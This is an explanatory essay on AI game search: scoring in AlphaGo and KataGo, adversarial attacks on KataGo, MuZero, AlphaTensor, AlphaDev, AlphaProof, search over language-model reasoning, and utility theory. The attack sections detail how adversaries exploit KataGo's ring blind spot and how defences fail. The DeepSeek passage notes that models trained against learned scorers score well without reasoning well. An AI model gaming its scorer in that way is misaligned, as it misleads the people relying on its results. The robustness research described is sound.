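AlphaGo's outcome score counts a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty points. Suppose a program has to choose between two moves. Move X wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. Move Y wins by 20 points 80% of the time and otherwise loses by 5.

| Move | Chance of winning | Average outcome score | Average margin in points |
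| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 95% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Y | 80% | 0.60 | 15 |

A program that maximises its chance of winning plays X, and one that maximises its average margin plays Y. X is the right move in a tournament, because the margin doesn't affect who gets the prize, but Y is better when two friends bet money on every point.

The two scores also favour different moves when the program is behind. Suppose it can lose by 5 points for certain, or start a fight that wins by 1 point 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 40. The fight is the only way to win, so a program that maximises its chance of winning will start it. The average margin after the fight is −35.9 points, so a program that maximises its average margin will accept the 5-point loss.

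KataGo's bonus for points is a compromise between these two scores. If ten extra points are worth about six percentage points of winning chance, then Y's 14.55 extra points are worth roughly nine percentage points. Y's winning chance is 15 percentage points lower than X's, so KataGo would still play X. If Y won 90% of the time, KataGo would probably choose Y, but AlphaGo would still play X.

AlphaGo's score ignored points, and this showed in its games. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on how people can beat Go programs, mentions the "somewhat slack moves" that AlphaGo played when its estimates put it far ahead. A slack move gains fewer points than another available move. If a safe move gives up three points but raises the chance of winning from 99% to 99.2%, AlphaGo's score favours it. If every sensible move wins equally often, the score doesn't distinguish a careful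 move from a wasteful one, and small errors in the network can determine which one AlphaGo plays.

These moves do AlphaGo no harm in a match, where only the winner matters. But because the score measures only the outcome, the program may play a move that is merely good enough, which is a problem for a student who wants to learn the best move in a position.

### The passing attack

In 2022, researchers found that KataGo could lose a game that a human referee would have awarded to it. They trained a second program, called an adversary, to play only against a fixed copy of KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that, unlike a program trained by self-play, the adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to KataGo's weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like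 any other player.

An untrained adversary would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo and learn very little about how to win. The researchers therefore trained it first against an earlier, weaker version and moved on to a stronger one each time the adversary's win rate passed 50%. The finished adversary beat KataGo's strongest network in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

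The adversary takes one corner and scatters a few stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. A human would regard those stones as dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary gets points for its corner, but under the computer rules KataGo gets none for most of its own area, because the adversary's scattered stones also border it.

The researchers had switched off the settings that make KataGo play as if under human rules, where the players agree on which stones are dead. Some people suspected that those settings had made it pass. KataGo had trained under many variants of the rules, with the current variant given to the network as an input, and the rules in this test were at least as common in its training as any others.

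Passing was a mistake by KataGo's own outcome score, because KataGo could have won under the computer rules by capturing the stray stones first. The loss therefore doesn't show that the outcome score was wrong, even though to a human player the wrong side seems to win under these rules.

A little search usually exposes this mistake. If a search follows KataGo's pass with a pass by the opponent, the game ends and the rules determine the exact result. When KataGo searched with just eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. It rose to 88% when the adversary used a more compute-intensive method that also simulated KataGo's search.

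The researchers then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until its only remaining legal moves were inside its own completely safe territory. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against the adversary. But the rule created a new weakness in positions with a *seki*, a standoff where whichever player moves first loses stones. In one such position, KataGo would normally have passed and won by 8.5 points, but the rule forced it to play into the standoff and it lost by 25.5.

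### Move 78

AlphaGo lost the fourth game of the 2016 match even though it was playing for the right outcome. The low prior of Lee Sedol's 78th move may not fully explain the loss, since AlphaGo's search chose its own move 37 in the second game despite an equally low prior. The value network probably also misjudged some of the positions after move 78. A few visits to that move would not have helped the search much if they all returned the wrong score.

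Move 78 is one move in one game, so we can't tell from it whether AlphaGo had a general weakness or Lee had found an exceptional move in an unusual position. Later researchers could play thousands of games against KataGo, and they found a weakness that an opponent can exploit repeatedly.

### The cyclic attack

After KataGo's new rule stopped the passing attack, the researchers trained another adversary against the protected version. This one learned to capture a large group of KataGo's stones. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary usually builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

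The attack also works against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of another 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. Because the sample is small, the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

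During these games, KataGo's value network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring. The error is in this value estimate, not in the outcome score, because KataGo really does lose under rules that everyone accepts.

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. A search corrects a bad estimate when it reaches a position that the network scores correctly, such as one where the ring has already been captured. Until then, it mostly averages scores from positions that contain the same doomed ring, and the network makes the same mistake in each of them. Averaging doesn't cancel these errors because they all favour KataGo.

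KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single rating scale can put these players in order. KataGo's high rating reflects its results against opponents who play normally, and does little to predict its results against an opponent trained to exploit its errors.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server, without computer help. He even won after giving the program nine free stones, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Others have used it to beat several other leading Go programs.

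### Why a ring of stones is hard to judge

Wu, who wrote KataGo, has suggested that the network learned a way of counting a group's liberties that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. As an illustration, each stone could pass a count of liberties to its neighbours, which would add their own and pass the total on. Each liberty would be counted once in a branching group, but in a loop the count could travel all the way round and the network might add the same liberties again, so a group that is about to die would seem to have plenty.

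*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubts that this is the whole explanation, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems about groups with liberties inside them. Wu replied that this result supports his theory. He argued that the ring must be what matters, since KataGo handles inside liberties without a large ring but consistently fails with one.

Some evidence from inside the network supports this. The researchers compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The network's activations were similar up to its 25th layer, but a few groups of them differed sharply in the 26th. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same activations. This locates part of the error, but it doesn't show what calculation the network performs there.

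### Three defences

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first 0.08% of its self-play games started from them, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games in which the network used 4,096 visits per move.

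In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program instead of relying on the old attack. The last column of the table gives each adversary's training computation as a share of the defender's.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by defender | Games won by adversary | Training computation |
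| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
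| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Against the December 2023 network, one adversary found a different trick, the gift attack. KataGo places stones where the adversary can capture two of them, and KataGo gets nothing in return. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that KataGo then tries to recapture, but the ban on repeated positions forbids it. The adversary uses the extra move to bring a dead group back to life. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this ban makes illegal, and the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the ban.

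In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the May 2024 network with an adversary that builds a larger, more elongated ring. The adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

The second defence was to train KataGo and its adversaries in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With at least a little search, the final KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But it still lost 42% of its games at 65,536 visits to the ninth adversary, which had trained against this final version.

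Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. So the nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more. They also seem to have weakened its ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and most other strong Go programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board. A ring can stretch across most of the board, so these networks might fail to recognise it. Tseng and colleagues used only self-play games to train a transformer, whose attention step can connect distant points directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of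 three games against professionals.

A cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Unlike the other adversaries in the table, this one had far more training than its opponent, so the result doesn't show that the transformer can be beaten with little training. But the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That is surprising for a player that loses to amateurs, and it suggests that both kinds of network share the weakness.

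An amateur could have stopped all of the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captured the ring. The versions of the attack look much the same to a human and are about equally easy for one to answer. KataGo learned to answer the versions it trained on, but not to apply the same idea to a ring of another size or with a different group inside.

### What self-play leaves out

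Self-play can make an error hard to correct because the value network learns how games end under the program's own policy. If KataGo's policy almost never captures a ring, the player with the ring wins nearly all the training games, and the network learns to score the ring as safe. Because of that score, neither copy of KataGo tries to capture the ring, so few training games end in a way that would lower the score.

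In theory, some idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Ordinary self-play can fail to find one in games where strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that this problem matters less in games like Go as the players improve. But KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, which is strong evidence against relying on that argument.

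Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause of the weakness, because changing the type of network didn't remove it. A program whose opponents all match its strength and judge positions as it does may have little reason to explore moves that would expose a shared error. However, they didn't test this by training an equally strong Go program another way.

A later experiment suggests that self-play isn't needed to produce the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. The network then used search to play from positions that already contained a ring, and the original cyclic adversary beat it in 70.4% of the games.

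Large rings are probably rare in human games too, so the common cause may be that the networks were trained on too few of them. People also see few large rings, but they can apply what they know about liberties to a shape they have never seen. Adding examples to KataGo's training has helped against known attacks but has not removed the weakness, so the number of examples can't be the only problem.

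ResTNet did much better than the convolutional network, losing only 23.9% of its games. It also predicted who would own each point of these boards more accurately, cutting the average squared error from 2.58 to 1.07. An earlier version of the paper, *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024; neither Wu is KataGo's author), reports that the test consisted of 720 games from 24 fixed openings and that the adversary received no further training against the new network. KataGo's first defence also did well against an old attack, then failed against a retrained one. ResTNet's result is therefore encouraging, but it gives little indication of how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

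In summer 2026, KataGo itself moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. That claim is about normal positions, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness as KataGo, so the change of network alone gives little reason to expect new cyclic attacks to fail.

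### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Value estimates can also mislead people when a program makes no obvious mistake. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, using ordinary play rather than a trick like the cyclic attack. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the broadcast's computer estimates gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start and a lead of about 18.5 points.

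The conditions restricted KataGo's search. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move.

Shin still lost the first game. He had planned to avoid fights and protect his lead, but KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corners. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that the move may have been about a one-point mistake, yet it made a month of preparation useless. Shin's 103rd move, an attempt to split two white groups, put KataGo ahead for the first time. When he resigned after 245 moves, the estimate had KataGo winning by 28.8 points, a swing of about 47 points from the start.

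In the second game, Shin chose a long standard opening sequence that settled a quarter of the board within about 50 moves and left KataGo less room for complications. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he then started a fight in the centre, even though this lowered his estimated chance of winning. Shin said he would have avoided the fight if he had been short of time. He won by 4.5 points. In the third game, his estimated chance never fell below 95%, and he won by 11.5 points.

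If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 99%, he would have lost at least one of the three only about 3% of the time. Three games are too few to establish his true chance, but his own experience suggests it was much lower than 99%. Before the second game, he said he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with two stones. He had also said he would need three stones to have the advantage. The Korea Times reports that many experts would have considered a single win a success.

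The two views are compatible, because the 99% almost certainly applies to games between programs. A program that takes over Black's position with an 18.5-point lead can usually keep most of that lead. A human who loses an average of 0.15 more points per move than KataGo will lose the whole lead in about 120 moves, roughly as many as Shin made in the first game. The estimate of the lead could therefore be accurate even though the 99% was far too high for Shin.

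KataGo's choice of moves has the same limitation. The approach that upset Shin's preparation was more effective against him than it would have been against another program, but KataGo had no model of Shin, so that wasn't why it chose the approach. Shin also noticed that KataGo took no desperate risks when it was behind. KataGo's search scores a trap using replies as good as its own, so the trap gets a low score even if many people would fall into it. If the bonus for points was switched on, it would also have favoured a small loss over a wild gamble when the chance of winning was close to zero.

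## Where the method works outside games

Go provides four things that a planner rarely gets elsewhere. Its rules are an exact simulator, so a program can always compute which board a move leads to. Every game ends. A few lines of code can determine the winner, and nobody disputes the result. Losing a practice game uses up only computing time, so a program can lose millions. Dean argues that, given these conditions, the only technical problem left in Go was its scale.

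Most practical problems lack at least one of these. A doctor choosing a series of treatments has no exact simulator of the patient and can't practise on one a million times. A company may wait years for the result of a product launch, and people may then disagree about whether it was a success. Engineers can sometimes supply what is missing by training a network to act as the simulator, capping the number of steps, or writing a test that a computer can run.

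### MuZero's learned simulator

DeepMind's program MuZero plans without the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

- The representation function h turns the observations so far, such as Go boards or video-game screens, into a set of numbers called the internal state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
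- The dynamics function g takes an internal state and a possible action, and outputs the immediate reward and the next internal state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f outputs move probabilities and a value for an internal state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The search works much as it does in AlphaZero. MuZero applies h once, to the real position at the root. From there it uses g to follow each branch and f to get the priors and scores, so no real board appears below the root.

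To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, starts from one position and feeds g the next five actions from the record. At every step, it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the move probabilities with the search's visit shares, and the value with the result of the game. Atari video games are long and award points along the way, so for those it compares the value with the points from the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. MuZero then uses the errors from all the steps to adjust all three functions together.

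This training doesn't require the internal state to resemble a board or a screen, so the state can leave out a background that never affects the score. Earlier learned simulators were often trained to predict every pixel of the next screen, and used much of their capacity on details that didn't affect the choice of action.

In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero. It also played about as well as a search using AlphaZero's exact simulator when both had ten seconds per move, although MuZero had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second. Across 57 Atari games, it beat the previous best program in 42. Search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the gains levelled off at around 100 passes per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the learned simulator was less accurate in Atari.

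MuZero still depends on the other things Go provides. It needs a lot of practice in the real game, which enforces the rules. The main version used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to learn from less play used 200 million frames, or over five weeks.

### How a planner goes wrong in a learned simulator

A planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted score, and a prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the simulator is wrong. Suppose a route planner has learned to predict car journeys from recordings of careful drivers. None of them drove through a hedge, so the recordings don't show what happens to a car that does. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the car comes out undamaged, the planner will favor driving through hedges whenever that shortens the route.

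Comparing many plans makes this worse. Suppose 250 plans are all really worth 0, and the simulator's estimates have independent, bell-curve errors with a typical size of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.28. If a plan really worth 0.2 were added to the comparison, one of the worthless plans would get a higher estimate nearly four times in five.

An exact simulator limits the damage from wrong estimates. When a Go program looks further ahead, it replaces estimates with facts, because the rules determine exactly which stones come off the board. A program that uses a learned simulator must rely on more predictions the further ahead it looks, each based on the last.

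*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured these errors in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. MuZero's predictions were very accurate for the first few steps and got steadily worse after that, even for the actions it would normally choose. The errors were larger for sequences of actions it rarely chose. In the first two tasks, simulators from early in training were also bad at judging the better policies that the same program learned later. A search can't discover that a policy is good if the simulator predicts that it will do badly.

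To test how much this matters for planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random playouts inside the learned simulator and gave every action the same prior. The search failed completely in the lander task and in Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than a search with an exact simulator. When they restored the learned priors, search improved on the policy alone by a limited amount in the pole and lander tasks but never beat it in Breakout.

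In Go, the priors mainly save time by keeping the search away from bad moves. In MuZero, they also seem to keep it to familiar states, where the simulator is most accurate. In the pole task, simulated lines of play had smaller errors when the learned priors guided the search. These experiments show that errors limit planning, but not that a search favours them, as the route planner does with the hedge. The experiments also don't contradict MuZero's results in Go, because those searches always used the learned priors and the value network.

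### Compressing video

MuZero's first practical use was in video compression. A compression program has to set how much detail to keep in each frame. Using too much data on an early, static scene leaves too little for the action at the end, so the settings have to be planned together. Nobody has an explicit equation for how one frame's setting affects the later ones, which made a learned simulator attractive.

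*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to an encoder that YouTube uses. The state includes statistics about every frame, the amount of data used so far and the target for the whole video. The action is a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets the compression of the next frame. As in a game, the task has a definite end, the video's last frame, and the system can practice without doing harm.

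Winning was harder to define. A given level of quality might be excellent for a football match and poor for a talking head, and there is no opponent to compare with. In Go, self-play provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage of training. Mandhane and colleagues similarly had MuZero compete against its own past results. For each video and target, they kept running averages of its earlier quality and of how far it had exceeded the target, so the standard rose as MuZero improved. If the new attempt and the past average both stayed within the target, MuZero scored +1 for better quality and −1 for worse. Otherwise, it scored +1 for exceeding the target by less than its past average and −1 for exceeding it by more.

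Mandhane and colleagues found it crucial to train the network to predict measurements of the encoding, in addition to making MuZero's usual three kinds of prediction. KataGo similarly predicts who will own each point.

On 3,062 five-second clips, the best version of the program needed 6.28% less data than the encoder's standard method to reach the same quality, as measured by how closely the pixels matched the original. The program had trained on that measure. By VMAF, a measure meant to reflect what viewers perceive, the reduction was only 1.88%.

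The program used tree search during training, but in the test it took the setting the policy network ranked highest for each frame, without searching, because settings have to be chosen quickly. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. DeepMind (2023) later extended the work to grouping frames and choosing which ones to use as references. Dean also gives a figure of about 4% for MuZero's use in allocating memory on chips.

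### Problems recast as games

In other cases, researchers turned a problem that already had exact rules into a game for one player. DeepMind did this with matrix multiplication, short sorting programs and mathematical proofs, using systems based on AlphaZero.

| Program | State | Action | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaTensor | The part of the calculation still to be covered | Add one multiplication | −1 per multiplication, and a penalty for not finishing | 47 multiplications instead of 49 for 4×4 matrices, in arithmetic with only 0 and 1 |
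| AlphaDev | The program so far, and the contents of memory after running it on test inputs | Add one processor instruction | Correct outputs, and a short program or a short running time | 17 instructions instead of 18 to sort three numbers, and 42 instead of 46 to sort five |
| AlphaProof | The known facts and the goals still to prove | Apply one proof step, written as text | −1 per step | Three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

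A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two 2×2 matrices the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method, applied at two levels, multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, represent matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional block of numbers. For 2×2 matrices, the block contains eight ones, each marking a product needed in the answer, and zeros everywhere else. On each move, the player chooses three lists of coefficients that define one multiplication, and the pattern they produce is subtracted from the block. The player wins when only zeros remain. The usual method clears one entry per move and takes eight moves. Strassen's method takes seven, but some of its moves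 add new numbers that later moves must cancel. Counting the nonzero numbers left in the block would therefore be a poor guide to progress, much as counting stones is in Go. The paper's system, AlphaTensor, learned a value network that estimates how many moves are still needed.

AlphaTensor has more than a trillion possible moves at most turns, so it samples some from its policy network and searches only those. Finding the moves that reduce a block to zero is hard, but picking random moves and adding up their patterns is an easy way to make a block with a known solution, so AlphaTensor also trained on blocks made this way. Training on both these blocks and the real ones worked much better than training on either alone.

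The saving from 49 to 47 multiplications grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to blocks within a larger matrix. With six levels, enough for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it needs about 22% fewer multiplications. The 47-multiplication method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor didn't get below 49 for 4 × 4 matrices, but it did reduce the count from 80 to 76 for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix. When Fawzi and colleagues replaced the count of multiplications with the measured running time on a particular chip, AlphaTensor found methods that ran faster on that chip.

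AlphaDev builds programs out of a processor's basic instructions. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) applied it to very short sorting routines because larger sorting programs call them repeatedly. Checking such a routine takes little compute. For example, three different numbers can come in only six orders, so a computer can try them all.

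One of AlphaDev's improvements removes an instruction from the standard method for sorting three numbers. Part of that method computes the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B is enough. For routines that have to handle lists of different lengths, a shorter program isn't always faster, so Mankowitz and colleagues scored these by their running time, measured on 100 machines. The resulting programs were about 4–6% faster than the human benchmarks. The LLVM project has since added AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers to its standard C++ library.

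AlphaProof works in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small core program, the kernel, verifies the finished proof, so there is no dispute about whether the proof is valid. A program can search forever for a proof that doesn't exist, so AlphaProof stops when it reaches a computing limit.

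If a step splits the goal into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, and the score depends only on the part with the longest proof. Two parts that take three and ten steps score −10, not −13. This scoring favors splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a theorem prover needs many different problems to practise on. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were presumably wrong, but AlphaProof could still train by trying to prove or disprove them, because even a wrong translation is a precise statement. Experts translated the Olympiad problems by hand, because a wrong translation there would have meant proving the wrong theorem.

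AlphaProof solved three of the Olympiad's six problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days to solve each problem, training on variations of it, while human contestants have only hours. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research mathematics often requires new ones.

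These successes come from problems that researchers picked partly because they fit the method. In *Beyond Games*, Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023) reviewed 129 articles that applied network-guided tree search outside games. The method usually found better solutions than search alone or networks alone, but they warn that this could simply be because researchers tend to publish positive results. Świechowski and colleagues note that researchers often have to modify the standard search for practical problems such as transport and scheduling.

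### Searching over a language model's reasoning

A language model can solve a problem by writing out its reasoning before giving an answer. To search over this reasoning, a program treats the question and the text so far as the state, and the next reasoning step as the action. The simulator is exact, because adding a sentence to a text always gives the same longer text. The language model's probabilities can serve as priors.

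The search also needs a score for unfinished answers, which usually comes from a second network. One way to train this network is to have the language model finish the same partial answer many times and count how often it reaches the known solution. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the partial answer scores 0.25. As in Go, these attempts are playouts, and the score depends on the model that produces them. The score can also be too high for a partial answer with a faulty step, because a model sometimes reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

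With these scores, the program can search much as it does in Go. If everything that follows a step scores badly, it can go back and try a different one. A model that writes a single answer from start to finish has no outside score to use in deciding whether to go back.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its paper on the R1 language model that it had tried both step-by-step scoring and tree search without success. It gave three reasons for abandoning step-by-step scoring:

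- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and people couldn't label enough steps by hand.
- A model trained against a learned scorer tends to find ways of scoring well without reasoning well, and retraining the scorer takes extra computation.

DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaZero's training cycle with tree search. The search would find better answers, and training on those answers would improve both the language model and the value network. DeepSeek found that there were far more possible texts than possible chess games, so it limited how many continuations the search could try from each point. But the search could then get stuck on mediocre answers. The value network guided every step of the search, and DeepSeek couldn't train one accurate enough to keep the cycle improving.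 It still thought that search with an existing value network could improve answers when the model is used.

The size of the search space is probably the weaker of these two explanations. A 1,000-word text drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ for Go. But AlphaTensor has more than a trillion possible moves per turn, and AlphaProof can write any text as its next step. Both systems handle this by sampling a limited number of moves from a trained network.

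AlphaProof is an especially useful comparison because its network is a kind of language model, with 3 billion weights and initial training on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text. Its search works even though its moves are text. Lean determines what counts as a step, rejects invalid steps and confirms every finished proof, so AlphaProof's value network learns from certain results. DeepSeek had no such checker for the steps of ordinary written reasoning.

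*rStar-Math*, a Microsoft paper also from January 2025, fits this explanation. It reported that tree search with a learned step scorer worked well for small language models. Training and search together raised one model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 58.8% to 90.0%. Each reasoning step came with code, and the program discarded steps whose code failed to run. The scorer also learned only which of two steps was better, which is easier than giving each step an exact score. So DeepSeek's failure doesn't rule out tree search for language models. However, running code is a much weaker check than Lean's and is of little use outside mathematics and programming.

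### Training on checked answers

DeepSeek had more success with a simpler method. The language model writes a group of complete answers to the same question, and a program checks whether each final answer is correct. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. On problems from a US mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of an early version called R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method closely resembles the training of AlphaGo's self-play policy, which made all the winner's moves more likely without judging them one by one.

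R1 answers a question by writing one long text, with no search tree and no second network scoring its steps. The text may include a failed approach, a correction and a fresh start, because such texts led to correct answers in training. Because it doesn't use a search tree, R1 is more like AlphaGo's policy network playing alone than AlphaGo with its search. Hubert and colleagues note that models trained this way, including R1 and OpenAI's o1, keep improving with more computation, both in training and when answering, where it allows longer reasoning. The improvement is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in computation adds roughly the same amount.

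AlphaProof uses computation for both training and search. As its training progressed, it needed far fewer search passes to solve the same share of problems, but more search still helped the fully trained program. On past Olympiad problems, increasing computation 360-fold, from two minutes to twelve hours on one chip, raised its success rate from 33.2% to 43.7%.

A model trained on checked answers needs the checker only during training, so it can later answer questions that no program can check. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score at the Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. AlphaProof had narrowly missed gold a year earlier. Lean can't verify proofs in ordinary language, so people had to grade them.

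## What a single number can and cannot express

AlphaProof and AlphaDev had scores that closely matched what their designers wanted, because a computer can check a proof or time a sorting routine. For most goals, a good score is much harder to write. A separate question is whether a suitable score exists, even for someone who knows exactly what they want and makes no mistakes in writing it down.

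### Four conditions for a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered this question for choices between gambles. Their theorem requires an agent's preferences to meet four conditions:

- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* An agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.
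- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* If A is at least as good as B, it remains so when both become part of a gamble. A 30% chance of A and otherwise C is at least as good as a 30% chance of B and otherwise C.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble in order of preference. As with the draw in chess, the numbers come from points of indifference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff scores 1 and Amsterdam 0, Bangkok scores 0.75.

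Because of independence, the traveller can score a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam by replacing Bangkok with its equivalent gamble. The toss becomes a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so it scores 0.375. Any gamble reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility.

The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to get A back, ending up with what they started with and less money.

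Independence is harder to defend, because many people violate it and stand by their choices. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. The version below uses 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

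Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1 because gamble 2 is certain, but prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. No utility function allows both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

One reply is that winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had $2,400 for certain, so it should count as a different outcome from winning nothing without that option. This makes the preferences consistent, but the score of an outcome then depends on what the person turned down.

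### Two careers, and a harm that no gain offsets

Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different. Suppose someone choosing between the army and the priesthood finds neither career better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher army salary would make the army the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A single utility function can't represent this, because the priesthood would have to score the same as the army both with and without the raise.

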